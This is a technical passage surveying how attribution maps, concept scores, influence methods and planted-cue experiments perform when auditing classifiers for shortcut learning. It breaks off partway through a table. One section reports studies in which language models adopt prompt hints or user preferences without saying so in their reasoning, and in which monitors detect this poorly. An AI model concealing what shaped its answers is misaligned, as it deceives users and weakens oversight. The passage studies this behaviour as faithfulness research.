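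w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the uninformative feature (the suppressor) gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative one. Gradients and integrated gradients give the suppressor a non-zero score, as do LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by varying parts of the input. Counterfactual explanations change its value. Keeping only the top-scoring features does not help, because the suppressor can rank first.

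Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the simple example the output equals y, so the covariance is Cov(d, y) = 0 for x₂ and Cov(y + d, y) = 1 for x₁. In a shortcut audit, however, this method gives a high score to a watermark that accompanies the label even if the model uses only the object, because the model's output still correlates with the watermark.

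It is unclear whether the model in the example "uses" x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, note that the output here does not depend on the disturbance. If the light becomes brighter, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same. But editing only x₂ changes the output. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. An auditor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease.

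### What an attribution can prove about the model

Some attribution methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to settle what their scores mean. SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input x with a baseline μ, such as a black image or the training data, and satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires the attributions Φ_j to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

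Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)].

If a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, linearity requires that each feature receive the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores need not reveal whether the model responds to a feature. Their auditor wants to distinguish models whose output stays constant when the feature changes by up to δ from models whose output changes by at least ε. She may apply any rule she likes to the attributions for one input. If the method is complete and linear, then

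specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here specificity is the probability of clearing a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that responds to it, each for the worst-case model of its kind. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with a single feature shows why. If the feature is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, completeness fixes its attribution at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The attribution is 1, although small changes around the actual input have no effect. Another model's output might fall from 0 to −1, then climb back to 0 and still be rising at the input. Small changes there would alter the output, but the attribution is 0.

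The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour being audited inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. The first fails if the baseline is a single black image and the auditor asks what happens when a tag turns black, so the theorem does not cover that question. Attributions can still mislead in such cases. For example, a model might output 1 if it detects a tag, a fence or both, and 0 otherwise. In a picture with both, SHAP gives each a score of 0.5, even though removing only one would not change the output.

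The models that training produces may be far from a theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify the features that most affect the output when changed by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests concerned single pixels, whereas an auditor looks at a whole tag, usually in many images. The results are a good reason not to read a pixel's score as the size of its effect, but they do not show that class-level summaries are worthless.

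Some reliable inferences remain. All the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes the auditor can simply query the model. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, n random queries detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and never flag a model that ignores the feature. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for a watermark of ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. Knowing in advance how to edit the watermark as a unit would make the search far cheaper.

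Correlated features also cause a problem when developers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and order all the features.

### Salience or informativeness

Experiments are needed to show whether real attribution maps follow what a model has learned. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested sixteen methods on pictures of simple block shapes, where the informative pixels were known. The methods often failed to beat random scores or an edge detector that ignores the model.

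Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a larger experiment with a watermark like the one on the horse pictures. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version. The confounded networks had clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUC was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

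Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of the network's training dataset. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice between confounded and balanced training data explained only 2–3%. The ratio for the watermark was highest in networks trained without any watermarked pictures.

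The methods seem to respond largely to brightness and contrast. Clark and colleagues reversed the number coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but three of the five methods now generally gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. In a second study, in which the lightness of the whole picture correlated with the class, four of the five methods gave lightness more weight in brighter pictures, again largely regardless of training.

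These results undermine the usual reading of the horse heatmaps, because a heatmap might have highlighted the source tag even if the classifier had ignored it. Averaging maps over a class does not help if every map has the same bias, and a segment attribution table could rank an unused tag first. The auditor could compare the maps with those of a balanced reference model, as some methods for recovering hidden subgroups do, but the difference between the two sets of maps was small in these results.

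Clark and colleagues used only one type of network and default settings, and their watermark was a fairly weak cue that matched the label in 80% of the pictures. A model that depended on a stronger cue might produce a more distinctive map. Some of the importance may also have been genuine. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test pictures, so the unfamiliar mark did worsen their predictions, which is a weakness of the model but not a shortcut.

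### When masking changes the prediction

LIME and SHAP estimate importance by hiding parts of the input, usually behind black or grey patches. Such patches may not appear in the model's training data, and its response to them can distort the estimates. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. An attribution method would therefore count the irrelevant areas as evidence for the tumour.

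This distortion, called missingness bias, pushes predictions towards particular classes. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked images (p′) and on the originals (p):

D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_k p′_k ln(p′_k / p_k).

The value is zero if the frequencies agree. If a model predicts "healthy" for 50% of the original scans and 90% of the masked ones, the value is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

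Developers can retrain the model on masked images or fill the gaps with more realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues instead add a linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked images agree with those on the originals. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did. The drawback for an audit is that the corrected model is not quite the one being audited. The correction is also fitted to all the original predictions, including any that rely on a shortcut.

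### From suspicion to test

An audit can use attribution maps only to raise suspicions, then confirm or dismiss them with an intervention test. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked this way, and their cutting and pasting of the horse tag remains good evidence whatever produced the heatmaps. But this does not show that the maps are good at finding cues worth testing. If they mostly follow brightness and contrast, an edge detector or a careful look at the pictures might yield much the same list of cues, and the list could miss dark or faint ones. Experiments with planted cues can measure how many false alarms the auditor must then test.

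The reply also assumes that the auditor can edit the cue and still have an image that could occur in reality. A photograph of a Ferrari with a horse photographer's tag meets this requirement. The training data may contain no such picture, but the test is meant to examine that unfamiliar combination. If the auditor instead covers the tag with a black rectangle, the model may react to the rectangle. The auditor can check for this by covering an equally large, unimportant area elsewhere in the picture. If that changes the prediction just as much, the test doesn't show whether the model relies on the tag.

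Even a flawless edit can mislead when the edited feature is a suppressor. In the earlier example, setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 4 raises the output from 1 to 4, but no change of lighting would produce that pair of values. The auditor can guard against this error by checking the training data for an association between the feature and the label, which a shortcut cue must have and a pure suppressor lacks. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" a model that merely subtracts a watermark from the picture would be unnecessary and could make it worse.

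Traces of the scanner or of the patient's age are the hardest cues to edit. A generator can change them, but it may also alter signs of disease, and the auditor cannot easily check whether it has. Scanning the same patient on another machine would be a cleaner way to change the scanner cue and would produce a natural image, but it would require collecting the data that the auditor lacked in the first place.

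## Experiments with planted shortcuts that the auditor does not know about

To replace an out-of-distribution test set, explanations must help the auditor confirm cues she suspects and also find cues she has not thought of, which is harder. Experimenters can test this by planting a cue in the training data, checking that the model relies on it, and then judging the explanations as someone unaware of the cue would.

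### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets. One model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and a third recognised ten breeds of dog. The shortcut was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always accompanied a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty stage.

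The spurious score, which measures how often adding the cue switches the prediction to the cue's class, was above 0.85 for these models and below 0.1 for the normal models trained for comparison. The experimenters therefore knew which models relied on the cue and could measure how much the explanations differed between the two groups.

For attribution maps they defined four measures. Each is the similarity between two maps:

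| Measure | First map | Second map | A useful method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Shortcut model, picture with the cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | High |
| CCM (cause for concern) | Shortcut model, picture without the cue | Normal model, picture without the cue | Low |
| FAM (false alarm) | Normal model, picture with the cue | Shortcut model, picture with the cue | Low |
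| FAM-GT (false alarm against the ground truth) | Normal model, picture with the cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | Low |

CCM covers the case where the auditor happens to look only at pictures without the cue. She can then become suspicious only if the shortcut model's maps look different from a sound model's.

The similarity is SSIM, an index that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues measured less than 0.00023 between two images of random noise and less than 0.005 between natural images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag they obtained these means:

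| Dataset | Attribution method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
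| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

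K-SSD is high because the maps of a shortcut model mark the tag when the picture contains one, but FAM-GT is nearly as high. For the bone-age model with integrated gradients, the two figures are 0.67 and 0.46, so the map carries some information about whether the model uses the tag. For the dog photographs, the gap shrinks to 0.02, and with plain gradients it is reversed (0.71 and 0.76). An auditor who sees the tag marked on a dog photograph therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model uses it. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, which used a weaker cue and other methods, had similar results.

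The blur gave worse results. K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps hardly marked the blurred area even for models that depended on it. For every dataset and method, the shortcut model's map of a blurred picture was more similar to the normal model's map of the same picture than to the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues (2021) also found attribution methods ineffective for cues without a visible outline.

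### Concept scores and influential training examples

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues used these regions and the planted cues as concepts for TCAV. They compared sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assesses whether two samples could come from the same distribution. They could detect the model's reliance on the tag or the stripe by testing that cue as a concept, but this did not work for the blur.

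With the planted cue left off the list, the test found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal one. The scores for joints and wrist did not show that something else determined the prediction. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, because normal models did not appear to rely on the cues.

ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering them, so the auditor doesn't have to supply the list. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Segment attribution tables without prompts could have the same problem, although newer segmentation models may well do better.

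When the test X-ray had the tag, tagged X-rays made up a larger share of the most influential training examples in a shortcut model than in a normal one. But an auditor who does not know about the tag has no reason to pick such an X-ray. One common quality check even misleads her. It measures the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a sound model relies on similar cases. This share rose in the shortcut models, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class, so the defective models looked more trustworthy.

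### What people make of the explanations

Similarity scores are a poor substitute for a person, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters told one group about possible shortcut cues and kept the other group blind. The median ratings were as follows, with asterisks for statistically significant conditions:

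| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, blind | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who were shown concept scores rejected the shortcut model. The blind participants did not reject it, whichever kind of explanation they were shown, which is the result that matters for an audit of unknown shortcuts.

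Still, maps and concept scores may have made blind participants slightly more wary of the shortcut model in particular. Without explanations, these participants gave it a 4, and each kind of explanation lowered that to 3. With maps or concept scores, they still gave the normal model a 4. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, since the informed control group, which saw no explanations, gave the normal model a 3 and the shortcut model a 4. A rating in the middle of the scale would also be unlikely to stop a deployment.

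Earlier user studies, which Adebayo and colleagues review, mostly agree. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed people the coefficients of a linear model of house prices, which is about as transparent as a model can be, and they still found it hard to spot its mistakes. Chu and colleagues (2020) and Shen and Huang (2020) obtained similar results with deep networks. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that relevance maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), attribution maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training pictures. These tasks differ from a shortcut audit, and none of the participants had the class-level summaries described earlier, which make the task easier by showing a person 20 tagged heatmaps in one cluster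 instead of single maps.

### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measures and to part of the conclusion. They made artificial explanations for a task with simple shapes and a planted stripe. "Ideal" heatmaps marked the stripe or the shape, whichever was appropriate for the model, and "random" heatmaps were noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on K-SSD, 0.991 on CCM and 0.990 on FAM, while the random maps scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996. A reader could not tell from these scores that the random maps were worthless. Readers also cannot compare a heatmap's SSIM with the significance test for a concept score, because the units differ.

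Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and must guess whether the explained model relies on the cue. Half the explanations come from shortcut models, so before looking the classifier faces one bit of uncertainty. If P_s and P_n are the distributions of explanations from shortcut and normal models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

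loss = 1 − D_JS(P_s, P_n),

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The loss thus measures how much the explanations give away, whatever their format. In practice the trained classifiers fell short of this optimum and their loss was hard to estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier extracted nothing. The random heatmaps scored 0.512 and the ideal ones 0.823.

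For the real test, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models for each cue, each with different random starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, contain computer-generated shapes.

| Dataset | Planted cue | Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
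|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square in a corner | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| | Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square in a corner | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| | Noise over the whole image | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores exceed 0.5, even those for noise, which has no outline. More surprisingly, the classifier often succeeded on pictures unrelated to the shortcut. For 3dshapes pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes, it recognised the shortcut models from heatmaps with at least 98% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use to identify the shortcut models.

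#### What a CCM of 0.37 means

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the maps for pictures without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their CCM values that these maps give no warning, while Cardozo and colleagues find plenty of information in them.

The bone-age figures fit that conclusion badly. The CCM values are 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues' own scale classes this as weak similarity, so the shortcut model and the normal model produced rather different maps of the same untagged X-rays. By their definition, a warning is unlikely only when the CCM is high. Guided backpropagation has a high value of 0.75, but methods of its type are known to respond little to a network's upper layers, so it might give similar maps for almost any two models.

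A low CCM does not prove the opposite either. Two normal models that start from different random weights may also produce maps with a similarity of 0.37, in which case the difference has nothing to do with the tag. The CCM figures include no such baseline. Cardozo and colleagues' design provides one for their own data, because their classifier must work on unseen models with new starting weights. The classifier still reached 84% to 90% with heatmaps of dSprites pictures from the shortcut class without the cue, which is close to the CCM situation. Such heatmaps therefore contain the information the classifier needs, at least for simple shapes, but whether they do for X-rays remains open.

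Cardozo and colleagues' complaint about random maps is also weaker than it looks. Two random maps had an SSIM of 0.996 in their set-up, whereas Adebayo and colleagues measured almost zero between random images. The index evidently depends heavily on the size and scaling of the maps, so we can infer little about the bone-age results from the 0.996 figure. But it does show that one fixed scale of "weak" and "high" SSIM cannot work for every experiment.

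The dispute is of limited importance to an auditor, because the classifier learned from 140 models that the experimenters already knew to have or lack the same planted cue. Anyone able to build such a collection would already know which cue to look for. An auditor has only one model, has no shortcut-free counterpart to compare it with, and apparently cannot see the difference by eye. The result would become useful if a classifier trained on many known shortcuts could recognise an unfamiliar one, which this experiment did not test.

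### Naming what the maps have in common

Newer methods are meant to spare the auditor from interpreting the maps. Sound suits this because a program can cut out the important moments and pass them to another model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the recordings used to train a classifier of spoken emotion, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. But in the example shown, the cough also had some importance for a model trained on the original recordings, although the word "great" had more.

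Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turn such explanations into a class-level summary in words:

1. Divide a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence various combinations of them and record how the classifier's output changes. A simple model fitted to these changes gives each segment an importance score.
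2. Keep the top 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains, for 30 clips per class.
4. For each of the six sets of descriptions, ask a language model for five concepts that recur within the class and do not occur in the others.
5. Keep a concept only if at least three of the six sets produced it.

They created known shortcuts by selecting clips in which a second sound accompanied the target class and training a classifier on them. They tested each classifier on target clips with and without the second sound. Recall here is the average of recall on the target class and recall on all other clips.

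| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concepts found (number of the six models that agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
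| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

In the first four pairs, recall dropped significantly without the second sound, so the classifier had learned a shortcut. Three of the four shortcuts appeared by name in the summaries. The wind appeared only as "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to trace back to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

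This last pair is the negative control, and the strength of the experiment depends largely on it. Laughter was present in the applause clips, so a method that only described their contents would also have reported it. The clock result suggests that the method describes what the classifier relies on instead, but a ticking clock may just be harder to hear than laughter. Bolaños and colleagues also point out that the shortcut sounds were absent from the concepts of classifiers trained on clean clips. This is weak evidence, because the clean clips for the target class excluded those sounds by design. Explaining a clean classifier on clips with laughter would be a stricter test.

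They report no false alarms, but they count only the planted sounds. For the clean applause classifier, the method also returned "beep" and "explosion". The explosion was a misheard burst of clapping. The beep seems to come from background music that the silencing had cut into short pieces, and 15 of the 30 clips had music labels. An auditor who didn't know which sounds were planted would have to investigate both, and the music might be a real shortcut.

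### Flagging unusual reliance on image or text

A model that receives a picture together with a text can have a shortcut in either. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, look for predictions in which the balance between the two is unusual for the model. Their method first generates a counterfactual, a similar picture and text for which the prediction changes. It then restores the original picture, the original text or both, and measures the model's score v for its original answer each time:

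Φ_image = v(image) − v(none)

Φ_text = v(text) − v(none)

Φ_interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

Suppose that v is 4 for the original input, 3 if only the picture is original, and −2 if only the text is original or if neither is. The picture contributes 5, the text 0 and the interaction 1, which add up to the total change of 6, so the model has relied almost entirely on the picture.

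A large contribution from the picture may be legitimate, so the method compares each input's result with those of a reference set of other inputs. It flags the input if the distance to the 25th most similar reference result is unusually large.

Hasić and colleagues planted a small corner marker or a line of text naming a site in handwritten-digit data, and a hospital marker in chest X-rays paired with reports. They measured detection only on inputs where they had verified that the classifier followed the shortcut. With the threshold set at the most unusual 10% of the reference set, the method flagged every input with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with the text shortcut, with no false alarms. Doubling that percentage raised detection of the text shortcut to 81.0% but produced false alarms on 4.4% of the ordinary digit inputs and 6.7% of the ordinary X-rays. The edits also showed where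 the shortcut was. In the X-rays, the edited area overlapped with the hospital marker by 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The samples were tiny, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 18%, a group of 15 inputs would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The composition of the reference set is a more serious limit. The set contained 200 digit inputs or 100 X-rays, with only four examples of each type of shortcut. A shortcut input therefore had at most four others like it, and its 25th neighbour had to be a distant ordinary input. If the shortcut were as common as the source tag on the horse pictures, about 40 of 200 reference inputs would contain it. The 25th neighbour would then probably be another shortcut input, and the prediction would look typical. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that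 the method may miss common shortcuts. It might also miss a shortcut in the text of the X-ray reports, since the text already supplied 71.7% of the attribution on ordinary cases. They did not plant a shortcut there.

### Tracing an error to part of a training image

A heatmap can only mark what is in the picture. Bacha and George (2025) show in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* how this can hide a shortcut. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and placed a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such picture, Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, marked the sheep. This would suggest to an auditor that the network had relied on the right part of the picture but misclassified the animal.

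Their method applies the heatmap to the training picture instead. It starts with a measure of influence, the cosine of the angle between two gradients of the loss L with respect to the network's weights θ:

S = cos( ∇_θ L(test image), ∇_θ L(training image) ).

If S is positive, a training step on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image. The derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training image then shows which parts of the image most affect S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps of these derivatives highlighted the square.

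To check that such maps highlight pixels that matter, Bacha and George kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels and trained the network for one step on the result. On average, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083.

They also varied how common the cue was. In a dataset of dogs, ships and cars, they put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs, in 17 steps, and trained a new network each time. As the share rose, the networks increasingly classified ships with a patch as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. For each patched ship, Bacha and George then found the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer and measured how much of the strongest attribution fell inside the patch. This fraction also rose with the share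 of patched dogs, so the maps changed with the model's growing reliance on the cue, unlike the heatmaps in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

But both experiments begin with a picture that breaks the correlation. The misclassified sheep came from test data without red squares, which is an out-of-distribution test set. In the other experiment, only someone who already suspects the patch would paste it onto a ship. With ordinary held-out data, nearly all the sheep would have the square, and the network would make few mistakes to investigate. The method could still help an auditor who has a few unexplained errors, if some of them break the correlation.

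### Hints in a language model's prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is also an explanation, and unlike a heatmap it can name the cue. Experimenters test it by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that favours one option. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning states that the model used it. The cue comes from the prompt rather than the training data, but an auditor who reads only the explanation faces the same problem of discovering what influenced the answer.

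Anthropic publicised the test in 2025. When a hint had influenced its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to agreement with the user (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

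The rates depend on which classifier is used. In a separate analysis, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Their overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points, and for hints about the user's opinion, two of them agreed barely more than chance would predict. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that the models really differ.

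Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an account that omits the hint may only be incomplete, since a short text cannot report everything that happened in the network. Many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models. When the models could write more, they mentioned the hint far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. The objection is strong if the aim is to judge the model's honesty, but it is less reassuring for an audit, because an auditor who does not know about the hint cannot fill in what an incomplete account leaves out.

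Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026 with cues closer to ordinary use. The cue reveals a preference of the user, for instance for liberal or conservative positions. It arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's email, and it either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it from raw material. Gema and colleagues set a higher bar than a mention: the reasoning must state the decision to tailor the answer. If C is the share of answers that match the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the rate of silent adoption is

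U = C × (1 − V).

With C = 0.5 and V = 0.2, for example, 40% of all answers match the preference without a word about it.

In all 15 models, V was lower for cues that arrived through a tool than for the same text in the user's message, and lower for implied preferences than for stated ones. The gap in V between message and tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the corresponding gap in U, the rate of silent adoption, by at most 0.07.

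When a model's reasoning doesn't mention the cue, its answer may sometimes match the planted preference by coincidence. Each question has two opposing sides, and across the four conditions the answers matched the preference in only 43% to 58% of cases. A model that ignored the cue would still match the preference sometimes, and would have no reason to mention the cue in its reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue, but they cannot rule out coincidence for any single answer.

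Two other language models also monitored the transcripts to detect whether an answer had adopted a preference. Both did worse where silent adoption was more common. Access to the reasoning detectably helped the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the cue was in the user's message but not when it came through a tool.

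## An audit without an out-of-distribution test set: the action-recognition experiment

The planted-cue experiments above mostly judged explanations of single predictions. Hinns and Martens tested a class-level summary called the segment attribution table, which averages the heatmap scores of named image regions over many images. They asked whether an auditor without an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set could use such tables to find a shortcut. One of their experiments uses photographs of people in typical surroundings, and the other uses images of horses and zebras with planted watermarks.

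### Actions and their usual surroundings

The photographs come from the Biased Action Recognition (BAR) dataset, which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built for *Learning from Failure*, a paper on training networks to avoid shortcuts. They collected images of six actions from two research datasets and Google Image Search. Paid online workers then checked whether each image clearly showed the action, and whether it showed the surroundings in which people usually do it. Images with the usual surroundings went into the training set and the others into the test set. The examples of unusual surroundings below are from *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022).

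| Action | Usual surroundings (training set) | Unusual surroundings (test set), example | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Rock wall | Ice cliff | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | Underwater | Indoors | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | Water surface | Forest | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | Paved track | Ice | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | Playing field | Cave | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | Sky | Beach | 279 | 131 |
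| Total | | | 1,941 | 654 |

In the training set, the person and the surroundings both predict the label, and nothing in the images favours one over the other, as *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out.

Some of the test images are not counterexamples to the shortcut. A photo of someone on an indoor climbing wall lacks the usual rock, but nothing in it suggests a wrong class. A photo of a diver leaping from a cliff would be a counterexample, because the rock suggests climbing. Nam and colleagues assume that most of the test images contradict the shortcut, but the workers did not check this.

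### The tables for two networks

Hinns and Martens trained a small neural network on the BAR training set and called it the biased model. They trained a less-biased model with the same architecture on the training set plus a selection of test images, and used data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, for this model.

The table below gives the mean ranks that Hinns and Martens report for seven regions in each of three classes. Each mean covers only the images in which the segmentation model found the region. Rank 1 is the most influential, so a positive change means the region lost influence.

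| Class | Region | Biased model | Less-biased model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Rock | 2.21 | 3.03 | +0.82 |
| | Person | 2.25 | 1.91 | −0.34 |
| | Dirt | 2.55 | 3.07 | +0.52 |
| | Tree | 2.69 | 3.04 | +0.35 |
| | Mountain | 2.78 | 3.08 | +0.30 |
| | Grass | 2.79 | 2.79 | 0 |
| | Sky | 2.96 | 2.74 | −0.22 |
| Diving | Sky | 2.44 | 3.06 | +0.62 |
| | Water | 2.51 | 3.49 | +0.98 |
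| | Sea | 2.68 | 3.31 | +0.63 |
| | Mountain | 3.15 | 2.72 | −0.43 |
| | Wall | 3.87 | 4.24 | +0.37 |
| | Person | 4.21 | 3.88 | −0.33 |
| | Tree | 4.92 | 4.63 | −0.29 |
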